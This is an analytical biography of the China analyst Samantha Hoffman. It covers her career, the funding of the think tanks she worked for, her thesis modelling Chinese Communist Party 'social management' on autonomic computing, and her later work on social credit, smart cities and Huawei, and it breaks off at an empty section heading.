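# Samantha Hoffman: career and research on the Chinese Communist Party's state security

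## Education and career, from Florida State University to 2026

Samantha Hoffman is a political analyst who studies how the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) keeps itself in power. She has written most about how the Party uses data and automation to do this, at first inside China and later abroad.

Hoffman writes of the "Party-state" because she treats the CCP and the government bodies it directs as one system. The two are formally separate. China has ministries, courts and a legislature, and the Party has its own committees and departments. *About the project* (Hoffman, Hoja and colleagues, 2023) describes how little this separation means for propaganda. The Central Propaganda Department is a Party body, but since a reorganisation in 2018 it has administered the state's film, publishing and broadcasting agencies, and in late 2023 its deputy head was also the government's minister of culture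 and tourism.

Hoffman translates *guojia anquan* as "state security", though English writers more often use "national security". *Guojia* can mean either the country or the state, and official English usage is inconsistent. China's civilian intelligence service is called the Ministry of State Security. The commission that the leadership announced in November 2013 has the same two words in its Chinese title, but is usually called the National Security Commission in English. Hoffman calls it the Central State Security Commission.

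She chose this translation because of what she thinks the leadership is protecting. In ordinary English, national security is the safety of a country and its people, chiefly from foreign attack. In her doctoral thesis, *Programming China* (2017), Hoffman took *guojia anquan* to mean the stability and legitimacy of the political system, and once wrote "(Party-) state security" to make clear whose security she meant. The threats she had in mind arise inside and outside the Party, and inside and outside China. On this view, a split in the leadership is a security problem in the same sense as a hostile army. But the translation presupposes her conclusion. Chinese officials also use *guojia anquan* for border defence and food supply, which any government would call national security, and a reader who sees only "state security" may miss that.

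### From energy policy to "social management"

Hoffman earned two bachelor's degrees from Florida State University in 2010, one of them in international affairs. Her mid-2026 biography at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington lists the other as Chinese language and culture, while older biographies list it as "East Asian Languages & Cultures". As an undergraduate, she interned in the UK Parliament for part of 2009.

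Hoffman went to Oxford in 2010 for an MSc in modern Chinese studies, planning to write about China's energy security policy in Central Asia. In the preface to her thesis, she recalls that the plan changed in her first term. She took a course on Chinese government and politics with Vivienne Shue, and her supervisor, Steve Tsang, suggested that she look into the United Front, the Party's work of winning over groups outside its own ranks. Both drew her from foreign policy towards domestic politics. In her master's dissertation, which earned a distinction, she concluded that Chinese investment in Central Asian energy was partly an attempt to stabilise China's own volatile western border region. By 2017 she was no longer sure she would reach the same conclusion, but she saw in it the start of her doctoral idea that the Party does not keep internal and external security apart.

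Hoffman found her research subject in 2011, the year she finished the MSc, while she was an intern at *China Brief*, a periodical of the Jamestown Foundation. There she first came across the term "social management", the Party's name for its process of shaping, managing and responding to society and its own members. Jamestown is a research institute in Washington that began in 1984 as a platform to support Soviet defectors, according to Small Wars Journal. Peter Mattis, who edited *China Brief* at the time, commissioned her first article on social management about a year later. It appeared in 2012, shortly before the Party congress that brought Xi Jinping to power.

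Mattis became a regular collaborator. When the leadership announced the new security commission in 2013, he and Hoffman each had an article on it about three-quarters finished, and both had tied the commission to social management. They swapped drafts and published two joint articles, one in *The National Interest* and one on the China Policy Institute's blog. They published a third in *War on the Rocks* in July 2016. Hoffman credits their conversations with part of the thesis's research on state security.

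### Consulting and the doctorate

From 2012 she had two consulting jobs alongside her own research, and both contributed to it. Until 2017 she worked for IHS Markit, a company that sold business data and risk analysis, where her work included building a database of social unrest in China. The questions in her PhD proposal came from that job and the *China Brief* article, and her thesis drew on a database of her own with nearly 10,000 unrest events.

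Her other client was the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute on defence and conflict. She worked there from November 2012 for Nigel Inkster, a former senior officer of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service. The work turned her towards military questions, and Hoffman writes that she came to see social management as more directly connected to defence research than she had expected. U.S. Congress' *Dr. Samantha Hoffman*, a biography that accompanied her congressional testimony in May 2019, dates her consultancy for IHS Markit from 2012 to 2017 and for IISS from 2012 to 2018.

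Hoffman received her doctorate from the University of Nottingham in 2017. Tsang supervised her again, with Andreas Fulda. A university scholarship paid for the degree. Her thesis presents social management as a self-regulating system, using a model she adapted from computing.

### Berlin, Canberra and Washington

In 2018 Hoffman was a visiting fellow at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a Berlin think tank that works only on China. She then joined the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), where she belonged to the International Cyber Policy Centre and did most of her best-known work. The Australian government set up ASPI in 2001 as a government-owned company to give ministers and the public advice on defence and security from outside the civil service.

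Her title at ASPI changed over time. The 2019 congressional biography gives it as "Non-Resident Fellow" in the heading and "Analyst" in the first sentence. By April 2021 she was a senior analyst, according to *Samantha Hoffman, Ph.D*, a biography from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. She held the same title a year later, when she published an essay on what she calls technology-enhanced authoritarianism, according to her Journal of Democracy contributor's page, *Samantha Hoffman*. Her name appears on an ASPI report as late as November 2023.

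Two American fellowships overlapped with her ASPI post. The congressional biography lists her in 2019 as a fellow at China Forum. An undated page from the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, *Samantha Hoffman, Ph.D*, lists her as a research fellow in China studies while she was also at ASPI. The foundation, based in Washington, commemorates people who died under communist governments.

Hoffman wrote for the National Bureau of Asian Research (NBR), an American research organisation on Asia policy, as an outside author in the spring of 2022. She contributed the first chapter, on digital infrastructure, to NBR's *China's Digital Ambitions* (2022), published that March. The author's note lists her as a senior analyst at ASPI. In April she discussed the findings with de La Bruyère, Cory and colleagues on the NBR podcast *China's Digital Strategy in Action* (2022). NBR introduced Emily de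 La Bruyère, who led the project, as one of its nonresident fellows, and Hoffman as an ASPI analyst and one of the report's authors. NBR lists the project under its trade and technology programme, the *Center for Innovation, Trade, and Strategy*. These records give no NBR title or term of appointment for Hoffman, and they do not show whether she took a post there later.

### Posts in 2026

As of mid-2026, CEPA's biography lists Hoffman as president, chief executive and co-founder of Arclight Labs, formerly ANS Analytics LLC. ANS are also the initials of the "Autonomic Nervous System", the model at the centre of her thesis. The biography does not describe the company's business or clients. It also mentions a forthcoming book, *China's Mobilization State*.

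She was also a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, where she had been an intern fifteen years before. Mattis, her former editor, has been its president since returning in the autumn of 2023, according to the foundation's *Staff* page.

Her third post was as an adviser to the Coalition on Secure Technology, a British group also called CIM-Coalition. CIM stands for cellular IoT module, a small component that connects a machine such as a meter or a vehicle to the mobile network. The coalition's website hosts reports on Chinese-made modules by Charles Parton, a former British diplomat. In his *Written testimony to the Select Committee* (2025), Parton names three dangers in relying on such modules: dependency on the supplier, disruption of the equipment and the flow of data out of the country. Hoffman had worked with him on this subject before, and in *Cellular IoT modules* (2023) Parton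 acknowledges her "significant technical expertise".

### Who paid for the work

Hoffman has spent most of her career at institutes that depend on grants and contracts, and critics of ASPI say its funders influence what it publishes about China. The Australian government is by far the largest of those funders. For the financial year 2019–20, ASPI (2021) reported A$4 million in core funding from the Department of Defence, 35% of its revenue, and another 32% from other federal agencies. ASPI's *2023–24 Annual Report* (2025) lists the same A$4 million from Defence, which made up 33% of the A$12.2 million total. Other federal agencies supplied 29%, overseas governments 14% and defence companies 3.6%.

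The journalist Marcus Reubenstein, writing on the Australian site Michael West Media while Scott Morrison was prime minister, called ASPI "a constant critic of China" and named the US State Department and foreign weapons makers as two of its biggest sources of funding. That ranking holds only if the Australian government is excluded. In 2019–20, Australia's federal and state governments supplied about 68% of ASPI's revenue, and foreign governments, companies and all other sources supplied the rest.

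Still, the institute's overall accounts are a poor guide to how any one project was funded, and the critics have a better case about individual projects. The State Department, which has a declared interest in exposing Chinese propaganda, paid for the study of China's propaganda system that Hoffman published with three co-authors in 2023. *Singing from the Songsheet*, an article on the Australian opinion site Pearls and Irritations, alleges that ASPI used State Department money to publish a China report full of errors and speculation, then deleted the line acknowledging the money. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge the department's funding of the 2023 study on the project's website.

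ASPI responded to criticism in an opening statement to an Australian Senate committee shortly before its 25th anniversary. It said its charter requires it to be non-partisan and independent of government. It added that its analysts publish opinions in their own names, that it has no collective view, and that it is one of the few think tanks to disclose every source of its funding in an annual report. ASPI had earlier also cited its internal and external peer review.

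Disclosure lets readers allow for a funder's interest, but it doesn't affect which subjects get funded. Peer review checks the findings more directly, though the circle of reviewers is small. The named reviewers of the 2023 propaganda study included Parton, who had thanked Hoffman for her help in a January 2023 paper. Nadège Rolland, Kenton Thibaut and some anonymous outsiders also read the study. Neither the funding nor the small circle of reviewers makes a finding false. Critics would have to show that from the evidence in the reports, and much of the evidence in Hoffman's work consists of Chinese company records and official documents that others can look up.

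ASPI's accounts suggest that if any funder has influence over it, it is more likely to be the Australian government than the US government. Australia's defence minister is responsible for the institute, and in June 2021 the defence department gave it A$5 million to open an office in Washington. In December 2024 the government released a review by Peter Varghese, a former senior official, who recommended that the government stop funding that office. Vinales and Greene (2024) reported in *Foreign policy think tank ASPI in the firing line after Varghese review* that ASPI would lose public money as a result of the review.

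Hoffman's personal income from governments is on record for only one short period. Before testifying to the House Intelligence Committee on 16 May 2019, she declared payments related to the hearing's subject on her *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* (2019), which House rules require of witnesses. The form covered 2017 to 2019.

| Year | Origin of the money | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
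| Not given | US government, through a private contractor | Fee for a talk, with hotels and an economy flight on top | $1,000 |
| 2019 | Canadian government, through a US citizen | Subcontracted work on a project | $8,000 |
| 2019 | Australian government | Fee for a speech, and a business-class flight | $2,000 |
| 2018 | Dutch government | Travel and hotel for a speech | about $1,500 |
| 2018 | Foundation affiliated with a German political party | Flights and two and a half weeks' lodging for meetings in Australia | about $11,000 |
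| 2018 | UK government, through a research institute | Fee and travel | about $3,600 |
| 2018 | Canadian government | Talk and paper, with travel | $6,400 |

The foreign items on the form total about $32,500, much of it for air fares and hotels. These are ordinary earnings for a specialist who gives talks, and nearly all of them came from governments allied with the United States. The form covers payments to the witness and to any organisation the witness represents. Hoffman ticked the box for "Self", so she did not have to report ASPI's own income from the State Department and Australian ministries.

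## The doctoral thesis: social management as a self-regulating system

Chinese officials use the term "social management" for policing, welfare, dispute mediation, propaganda and disaster relief. In her thesis, Hoffman argues that these activities belong together because they all help to keep the Party in power, and that the Party pursues them through benefits and force at the same time. She treats "social governance", the term that replaced "social management" under Xi Jinping, as a new name for the same process.

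The process applies to the Party as well as to the public. Hoffman distinguishes three groups: the leadership (the Politburo and above), the "Party masses" (the officials below it), and everyone else. The leadership can reach the public only through its officials, so it has to keep the officials in line first.

### The mass line and the engineers

Hoffman traces social management to the mass line, which Mao Zedong described in 1943. Party workers were to collect the people's "scattered and unsystematic ideas", turn them into policy, and explain the policy until people accepted it as their own. Information goes up and instructions come down, which makes the mass line a feedback loop. The political scientist Bruce Dickson has described its modern form as a way for the Party to hear public opinion on everyday government. Hoffman accepts that this is one of its functions, but stresses that the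 Party controls the loop and uses it to direct opinion as well as to collect it.

Cybernetics, the study of control through feedback, gave Party theorists another way to describe a similar idea. The rocket engineer Qian Xuesen published *Engineering Cybernetics* in 1954 while at the California Institute of Technology. The United States deported him in 1955, and by 1957 he was urging the Chinese Academy of Sciences to bring mathematical tools into the social sciences. His idea became more influential after the Cultural Revolution ended in 1976. In 1977, the Marxist economist Yu Guangyuan wrote that modern production management and social management, both based on automation, would need technologies from natural science.

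Song Jian, a cybernetics expert who revised Qian's book with him, wrote in 1984 that applying systems engineering to society would require defined targets and information channels, a professional staff, a central design department, and a senior official strong enough to overcome resistance. Hoffman attributes these proposals to Song in her thesis, but in her December 2017 paper for MERICS she attributes them to Qian and says Song summarized them. The ideas reached the leadership. Hu Jintao, who led the Party from 2002 to 2012, told Qian in 2008 that he had heard Qian's ideas at the Central Party School in the early 1980s, and connected them with his own policy of "scientific development".

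Hoffman also cites a speech by Jiang Zemin, Hu's predecessor, to a national science conference in May 1995. Jiang said China must "accelerate realising the informatisation, automation and intelligent-isation of economic and social management". This is good evidence that automation was an aim of China's top leaders by the mid-1990s, but weaker evidence of a design for a self-regulating system. The speech was about science policy and also covered pollution, disaster prevention and population control, and "economic and social management" may mean little more than running the economy and society.

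The computer networks the government built are more persuasive evidence. From 1993 it developed the Golden Projects, a series of networks for customs, banking, tax and other functions. By 2000 every province had an office network connected to a hub at the State Council, China's cabinet. Golden Shield, which began around 1998, linked the Ministry of Public Security to its local bureaus. Hoffman points out that many people confuse Golden Shield with the "Great Firewall", which censors the internet.

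### From computing to the Party

Hoffman found her model, "autonomic computing", in December 2015 in a book about software for NASA spacecraft, and settled on it almost at once. IBM coined the term in 2001. Computer systems had become too complex for administrators to adjust by hand, so IBM proposed that they should maintain themselves, much as the autonomic nervous system regulates heartbeat and breathing without conscious effort. Hoffman took the computing version as her model because engineers have to build such a system, just as the Party has to build reflexes that it does not naturally have.

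An autonomic system manages itself in pursuit of goals set by an administrator, who can widen or narrow the freedom of each part, whereas an autonomous system governs itself. Hoffman's political argument depends on this distinction. She reads calls for "self-management" or "public participation" in Party documents as calls for people to take on more of the work of governing while the leadership keeps control of the aims, though a foreign reader may see in them the beginnings of civil society.

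Each part of an autonomic system runs a loop known as MAPE-K. It monitors its own condition, analyses its surroundings, plans a response and executes it. The K stands for the knowledge that these steps share. Hoffman calls monitoring and analysis the "sensory channel", and planning and execution the "motor channel". Every response changes the situation, which starts the loop again. Engineers expect faults and try to keep any single fault from bringing down the whole system.

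Hoffman matches each of the four objectives of autonomic computing to a goal in chapter 37 of China's 12th Five-Year Plan (2011) and to an institution or programme.

| Objective | Meaning in computing | Goal in the plan | Chinese example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-configuring | The system rearranges itself as conditions change | Social management system | Central State Security Commission |
| Self-healing | It repairs faults and tries to predict them | Source governance | Grid management |
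| Self-optimising | It improves its own performance | Dynamic management | Social credit system |
| Self-protecting | It anticipates threats and limits the harm | Emergency response | National defence mobilisation |

Hoffman writes that she had already chosen her chapters when she noticed the list in the plan, and that the match reaffirmed her choices. But the match is not exact, because the plan calls for a social management system that combines the other three goals, while the computing model has four objectives of equal rank. Almost any government's plan would also cover organisation, prevention, adjustment and emergencies, even if cybernetics had not influenced it.

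### The Commission, social credit and mobilisation

The leadership created the Central State Security Commission to address a problem that Hoffman and Peter Mattis had both written about in *China Brief* in 2012. That summer, articles in journals of the Central Party School, which Xi then headed, criticized the Party's political-legal committees for reducing social management to keeping order. The committees oversaw the police and courts but had no authority over welfare or complaints offices. Hoffman saw a second problem in the personal power that came with running the system. Zhou Yongkang, the head of the central committee for political-legal affairs, largely controlled it at the time.

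The new Commission put state security policy directly under Xi. Provinces and cities then set up matching groups under their Party secretaries. Hoffman searched local government websites and confirmed that such a group existed in nearly every province. She also credits the Commission with coordinating the drafting of a series of laws between 2014 and 2017 on espionage, state security, foreign non-governmental organisations, cyber security and intelligence. The authorities had named only Xi and his two deputies as members of the Commission, so she inferred the rest from who sat at the main table at a meeting in February 2017.

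In her thesis, Hoffman describes the social credit system as a way to automate "responsibility", every citizen's duty to uphold the Party's leadership. Each grid covers a place, but people move between grids and spend much of their time online. She expected credit records to reach people wherever they were, including online, and to encourage them to change their behaviour before anyone had to intervene.

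National defence mobilisation is the system for directing civilian and military resources in a war, a disaster or an uprising. The government began setting up committees for it in 1994. Hoffman argues that the leadership was worried about loyalty as well as logistics. In 1989 Deng Xiaoping ordered the army to end the protests in Tiananmen Square, but General Xu Qinxian refused to pass the order to his troops. Seven senior commanders signed a petition for the army to withdraw. Two weeks passed between the declaration of martial law and its full enforcement. Iraq's rapid defeat in the 1991 Gulf War made such a delay look more dangerous. The mobilisation committees extend down to street level, where grid staff receive mobilisation training and some reportedly serve in the militia.

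### Grid management as a working loop

Under grid management, a city government divides a district into small cells and assigns staff to each. Hoffman traces the idea to systems of communal self-defence under the Song dynasty (960–1279). The modern version adds shared electronic data. Shanghai's police were using "grid policing" by 2001. In 2004 Dongcheng, a district of Beijing, became the first place to openly introduce the broader form, grid management, dividing itself into 1,593 cells.

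Suppose that several households in one cell fall out with a developer over a demolition. The loop would run as follows:

1. **Monitor.** The grid manager, who sits on a neighbourhood or street committee and is responsible for those households, reports the dispute.
2. **Analyse.** Staff at the district's command centre compare the report with other records, such as police video or hotel registrations, and judge whether the dispute is likely to spread.
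3. **Plan.** They decide whether to send a mediator, offer help through a welfare office, call the police, or do some of each.
4. **Execute.** The committee and the agencies act, and the result goes into the shared records, where it becomes knowledge for the next dispute.

The same staff and data are used both to help residents and to control them. After the 2008 Olympics, Dongcheng added social services to its grid, so an office that helped a resident could also learn more about the household. This is the clearest example of Hoffman's claim that co-option and coercion work together.

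It is hard to tell how well the grid schemes worked, because the available figures come from the people who ran them and Hoffman does not compare them with figures for districts without grids. Dongcheng's authorities claimed that in seven or eight months they had gathered 8,400 pieces of information on public opinion and resolved 630 disputes. Shanghai officials credited grid policing with a fall in criminal cases of 20.9% in one district and 40% in another. Hoffman also cites a 2017 Chinese article that criticised the weak links between grassroots staff and the departments that had to act on their reports. If those links fail, the system can detect a problem without responding to it.

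Hoffman usually applies the loop to periods much longer than a single dispute. In her chapter on self-healing, the sensory channel is the leadership's changing view of threats over several decades, and the motor channel is the construction of the Golden Projects and the grids. The model explains less at this scale, because most governments learn from events and change their policies over thirty years.

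### Archives and a database of unrest

Most of the evidence comes from official Chinese texts. Hoffman searched the archives of the *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, and the *People's Liberation Army Daily* for terms such as "social management" and "state security", and followed their use over the decades. She read every article from years with few and a selection from years with hundreds. She gave more weight to editorials and to articles by senior officials, and she also used laws, defence white papers and local government websites.

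This reading convinced her that scholars often mistook continuity for change. The method works well for tracing what the Party said, but it may understate how much the Party's practice changed, because official writers reuse approved phrases even when policy changes, and other readers cannot easily check the articles she left out.

Hoffman's unrest database for IHS Markit held about 2,000 events when she started the doctorate. She added to it almost every day until late 2016, using the social media site Weibo and two blogs that recorded protests, Molihua and Wickedonna. Each event had a map location, but the database was for companies worried about their assets, so she had to describe events in a narrow format that suited them.

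In the events in the database, the authorities' response to protest varied between town and country, by type of protest, by date, and by whether the protest was a single event or part of a series. Police were likely to meet a rural land protest with extreme and sometimes deadly force. A larger protest about pollution in a city might lead to clashes and arrests, but with less violence. Hoffman had planned to build case studies from the data to explain these differences. She dropped the plan as her archival work grew, and the final thesis uses the database only briefly.

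Hoffman questions the belief that rising unrest caused the Party's interest in social management. The usual figures are 8,700 incidents in 1993, 87,000 in 2005 (the last official count) and 180,000 in 2010 (a Chinese professor's estimate). Hoffman cites a Taiwanese figure of 110,000 for 1999, which would mean protest had fallen by 2005. She adds that the police had a reason to inflate the numbers, since more unrest would justify a larger budget. In 2015 Wickedonna counted 28,950 incidents, most of them with far fewer than 100 people. From this she concludes that the true number of protests with 100 or more people was probably between 6,000 and 87,000 a year.

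Her doubts about the official series are reasonable, but the upper limit is poorly supported, because a blog that depends on posts surviving online will miss events and can only give a minimum count. Her own data cover only 2011 to 2016, so they cannot show whether unrest rose in the 1990s, when the leadership began to use the term more often.

### Scholars who read China differently

The account closest to Hoffman's is "consultative Leninism", which her supervisor Steve Tsang proposed in 2009. Tsang also held that the Party listens to public opinion in order to direct it and tries to remove threats before they grow. Hoffman is more critical of scholars who place China on a scale between hard and soft rule. David Shambaugh, in *China's Future* (2016), described four possible paths for the Party: neo-totalitarianism, hard authoritarianism, soft authoritarianism and semi-democracy. Hoffman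 objects that hard and soft methods operate together. Richard Baum had counted government websites that invite public comment as a sign of softening, but she argues that such systems were always meant to strengthen control too.

The grids support her on this point. Still, the balance between the two methods can shift even if both are always present, and a scale can measure that balance. Hoffman accepts that there had been "palpable situational changes" in China since the Party congress of 2012. Her framework does not measure these changes, while Shambaugh's scale is at least an attempt to do so.

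Hoffman disagrees with Frank Pieke about both the nature and the age of social management. Pieke argued in 2012 that it was a corporatist re-engineering of society, in which the state works through approved organisations. He dated the term to 1998 or 1999 and traced it to writing on public administration. Hoffman replies that corporatism implies more autonomy than the Party will allow. She also found the term in a *People's Daily* report from August 1949, in which Sun Yi, a military commander in Hebei province, called for stronger "social management" as part of suppressing insurgents. The term also appears in the 1979 Criminal Law, which has a chapter on "obstructing the order of social management".

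These finds show that the phrase was in use before the 1990s, but not that the policy was. Hoffman writes that the term was rare and ambiguous under Mao, and Pieke's date of 1998 refers to its adoption as one of the basic functions of government. The phrase could have acquired a new and more definite meaning then. Corporatism also does not require much autonomy. Jonathan Unger and Anita Chan, who applied the idea to China in 1995, described a system that "dominates partly through surrogates".

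Hoffman disagrees less with Joseph Fewsmith, who saw social management as the Party's attempt to handle social tension with better services and stronger policing instead of political reform. She thinks this makes it sound like a single policy when it is central to the whole political system. But Fewsmith had already noticed that services and policing went together, and his narrower claim is easier to test because a researcher could check whether spending on both rose where unrest was high.

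Joel Wuthnow, David Lampton, and Andrew Erickson and Adam Liff wrote about the Central State Security Commission under its English name, the National Security Commission. Hoffman faults this literature for assuming that the commission is meant to manage crises, like the US National Security Council. She thinks it is meant to *pre-empt* crises, most of them political. Her best evidence is that the Party announced the commission in a paragraph on social governance.

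Some evidence supports the comparison with the American council. China's media use the English name, and a government with territorial disputes needs to coordinate its army and diplomats. Hoffman's list of probable members includes five generals and the state councillor for foreign affairs, who would be useful in a foreign crisis. The Commission could do both jobs. Wuthnow wrote in 2016 that it had "disappeared", but the provincial groups Hoffman describes are good evidence that it was still active, and low visibility is normal for Party bodies of this kind.

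### Intention and performance

The framework rests largely on official plans and speeches, which show what the leadership wants. Hoffman acknowledges this, calling the self-regulating system "only an ideal" and saying that the biggest obstacle is putting theory into practice. She found that the grids were incomplete and that efforts to draw people into managing themselves had not been effective. In the MERICS paper, she goes further, writing that "technology alone cannot eliminate the problems it attempts to resolve" and that the Party would always need propaganda and anti-corruption drives to control power and loyalty.

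These statements make the thesis more convincing as an account of what the Party is trying to build. They give less support to the abstract, where Hoffman suggests that systems thinking and technology may be stabilising authoritarian rule. That claim needs evidence that the system prevents crises or contains them better than older methods did.

The system also depends on honest reports from lower levels. Hoffman mentions the accusation that military hospitals hid cases during the SARS epidemic of 2002–03. Unlike a sensor in a computer system, an official who fears punishment has a reason to hide bad news, and faster networks will carry false reports as easily as true ones.

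The framework is also hard to prove wrong, because a successful reform counts as the system adjusting itself and a failed one as a sign that the system is unfinished. A fairer test would examine whether disputes were less likely to grow into large protests in districts with grids than in similar districts without them. Hoffman's database of thousands of dated and mapped events could have supported a first attempt, though its commercial format and reliance on social media would have limited the results.

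## Technology-enhanced authoritarianism: social credit, smart cities and the 2019 testimony

On 16 May 2019, Hoffman presented much of her thesis's argument to the Intelligence Committee of the US House of Representatives, as one of four witnesses at a public hearing on China. In her written statement, *China's Tech-Enhanced Authoritarianism* (2019), she dropped the computing model and used a plainer term, "tech-enhanced" authoritarianism, to mean processes the Party had been engaged in "for decades" and that technology now extended.

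In *Double-Edged Sword* (2021), a report for the National Endowment for Democracy, Hoffman wrote that technology adds to the Party's old methods of control and does not create fundamentally new ones. She thought analysts had focused on cameras and coercion and missed the political uses of technology that solves everyday problems. Her 2022 *Journal of Democracy* essay, *China's Tech-Enhanced Authoritarianism*, reused the title of her 2019 testimony. In it, she urged democracies to explain to their citizens why China's system threatens individual autonomy and free expression, and why their own is better.

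Other writers have adopted the term, though the clearest examples come from the National Endowment for Democracy (NED), which has published Hoffman's work. A NED survey (2025) credits her with the term, and another NED report, *Smart Cities and Democratic Vulnerabilities* (Kerley, 2022), quotes her on how public services and political control can merge. NED also publishes the *Journal of Democracy*.

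### The argument

Hoffman starts from her definition of state security, which puts the Party's rule first. On this view, even traffic control and business registration serve that rule, and the same system can both provide services and punish people. Hoffman writes that the border that matters most to the Party is the one "between the Party and everybody else". The threats to the Party include ideas, which cross national borders, so its control has to cross them too.

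She also argues that unfinished technology does not show that the Party lacks the intent to use it. She cites Greg Walton, who wrote in 2001 that the Party wanted to join a gigantic database to a surveillance network with face recognition, smart cards and credit records. Many readers dismissed this as science fiction, but Hoffman calls it "startlingly accurate". Walton was right about the technologies. But unfinished technology cannot show that the intent exists either, so this part of the argument, like the thesis, rests on official plans.

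Peter Mattis, Hoffman's frequent co-author, also testified. According to the transcript, the House Intelligence Committee's *China's Digital Authoritarianism* (2019), he told a congressman that he fundamentally disagreed with her premise that the Party's first priority was its own power. He saw the Party as China's means of becoming a great power, and thought people overlooked that ambition because they focused on domestic security. If he is right, a Chinese surveillance project abroad may have commercial or diplomatic aims that Hoffman's reading would leave out.

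### Smart cities and Xinjiang

A smart city uses sensors, cameras and shared data to run urban services. China had more than 500 smart city pilot projects ready or under construction in January 2019, according to Ekman. Hoffman sees these projects as the successors of the government networks and grid management she had described in her thesis. Two police projects also fed into the smart cities. Skynet, launched in 2005, put video cameras at major junctions and checkpoints. Sharp Eyes, launched in 2015, added platforms for sharing the footage and extended the surveillance to rural areas.

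Hoffman argues that the same technology can serve both public services and policing. Her simplest example is the smart electricity meter, which gives customers more accurate bills and may also help police notice "abnormal" behaviour that suggests an illegal gathering. She describes "city brain" systems, which pool data from government departments, as tools for managing traffic and getting ambulances to people faster. *Identifying potential human rights implications in Chinese smart cities*, a study of Chinese patents, describes the city brain as including a police command centre.

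At the hearing, Hoffman said that smart cities in China began in the 1990s, partly as a way to improve emergency calls. The problem was that an emergency could include a protest by people whose land the government had taken or whose employer had not paid them.

The committee's chairman, Adam Schiff, had opened with Xinjiang, where the authorities were holding Uyghurs and other Muslims in internment camps. Hoffman warned against treating the region as a laboratory whose methods might later spread. She said the systems in use there had first appeared elsewhere in China in the late 1990s and early 2000s and were only more visible and intrusive in Xinjiang.

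Hoffman told the committee that what was taking place in Xinjiang "is taking place across the country". She was right about the components of the system, such as grid policing, which Shanghai had in 2001, but much less right about how the police used them. Human Rights Watch had just reverse-engineered a police app in Xinjiang. The app was part of a platform that combined data on individuals and flagged those it rated as threatening, in a region with mass internment.

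### Social credit

The Party presents social credit as a way to build trust. Hoffman interprets this trust as one-way, in that the Party wants to be able to trust people and organisations to uphold its power. Records and penalties discourage them from leaving a deliberately vague zone of acceptable behaviour, while better services give them a reason to cooperate.

Hoffman told the committee that the central element of the social credit system was a unified code for each company, organisation and person, rather than a single score for each citizen. Officials could use the code to look up records in national and provincial databases. The system was "not the Black Mirror episode", she said, referring to a television drama in which people's ratings rise and fall with every social encounter. The Ministry of Public Security was reportedly preparing codes for Chinese citizens returning from abroad,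 and Hoffman suspected that the codes would eventually reach further overseas. The year 2020 was the end of a planning period, not the system's completion date as many reports had it, and the Party describes the work as unending.

Hoffman agrees with the legal and empirical researchers most sceptical of alarm about social credit that there is no single score. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, has argued for years that the system consists largely of regulatory records and blacklists, such as the courts' list of people who can pay a judgment debt but do not. Vincent Brussee, who studied the system at MERICS, found a patchwork of local and departmental schemes, often low-tech and aimed more at companies than at individuals. Both see most of social credit as an attempt to make people obey existing laws in a country where enforcement is weak.

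Daum and Brussee disagree with Hoffman about the system's purpose. She accepts that its parts are hard to integrate but denies that this shows a lack of "clear intentions". Daum's reading of the rules can show what an agency may record and punish, and Brussee's study of local practice can show how poorly the parts fit together, but neither can show what the leadership ultimately wants. The plans and speeches Hoffman uses are better evidence of that, but they reveal little about what happens to a shopkeeper with a bad record. A count of how many penalties were for political conduct and how many were for unpaid debts or unsafe food would help more than either kind of evidence.

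Hoffman had doubts about whether the system would work. It needs agencies and levels of government to share data, and officials competing for power have reasons not to. She still expected it to have some effect, because people who believe all their records are in one place will behave more carefully. But she did not think the Party could ever fully "normalize" people. She also said social credit and smart cities would not solve any problems, since a government that wanted to solve problems would have the rule of law and a civil society. That claim is hard to reconcile with her own examples of smoother traffic and quicker ambulances.

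### The airlines and Taiwan

Hoffman's best-documented case of social credit reaching foreign companies involved no advanced technology. In 2018 the Civil Aviation Administration of China wrote to dozens of international airlines, demanding that their websites show Taiwan as part of the People's Republic of China. The letter to United Airlines became public, and Hoffman quotes it at length. United had 30 days to make the changes and submit a "rectification report". If it did not, the regulator would record the company's "serious dishonesty" under Article 8, section 11 of its trial credit measures for the industry, discipline it under chapter 3, and refer it to the internet regulator and other agencies for further penalties.

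The credit measures connect the dispute to social credit. Their first paragraph ties them to the national plan for building the system between 2014 and 2020, and to State Council guidance on jointly rewarding honesty and punishing dishonesty.

Most of the airlines complied. American, Delta, Hawaiian and United held out until just before a deadline in late July. The Chinese authorities rejected several of their proposals, including separate websites for users in China. The four carriers then removed references to Taiwan and listed Taiwanese cities without a country, rather than adding "China" after their names.

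The letter is strong evidence that Chinese officials were willing to use a credit rule to press a political demand on foreign companies, about pages that customers read outside China. An account of social credit as purely technical regulatory compliance is incomplete without this. It is less clear how much the credit rule added. An aviation regulator can already put pressure on an airline that wants to fly to Beijing, and the companies might have complied with a letter that never mentioned credit. The four carriers also did less than the regulator had asked.

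### Huawei and the Intelligence Law

In 2019 several governments were deciding whether to let Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, build their 5G mobile networks. Much of the debate was about espionage, which Hoffman thought was too narrow a focus because the Party could also call on a Chinese company for other purposes, such as putting pressure on exiles.

Hoffman relied on the 2017 Intelligence Law, which obliges every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law" and to keep secret what they know of it. A company asked to help therefore could not disclose the request.

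Huawei replied that critics were reading too much into the law. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in January 2019 that no Chinese law required companies to install back doors. The Beijing law firm Zhong Lun had made a declaration in support of Huawei to the US Federal Communications Commission in May 2018, and the London firm Clifford Chance reviewed and supported it that November. According to Hoffman, both firms in effect treated the law's breadth as a reason to interpret it narrowly.

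Hoffman pointed to Clifford Chance's disclaimer that its paper was not a legal opinion on how China applies its law, which she considered the whole question. This point is weaker than it looks, since China does not license foreign firms to practise Chinese law and such disclaimers are routine. Her better argument draws on Xi Jinping's statement that governing by law "does not at all weaken the Party's leadership". If the Party can choose how to apply a statute, a careful reading of the text offers a foreign customer little protection. That makes Huawei a risk, but it isn't evidence that the company has handed anything over. When a congressman asked whether any city had complained of a back door in Chinese equipment, Hoffman said she had not seen such a complaint, partly because she wasn't sure how many cities were aware of the issue.

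### Counting projects abroad

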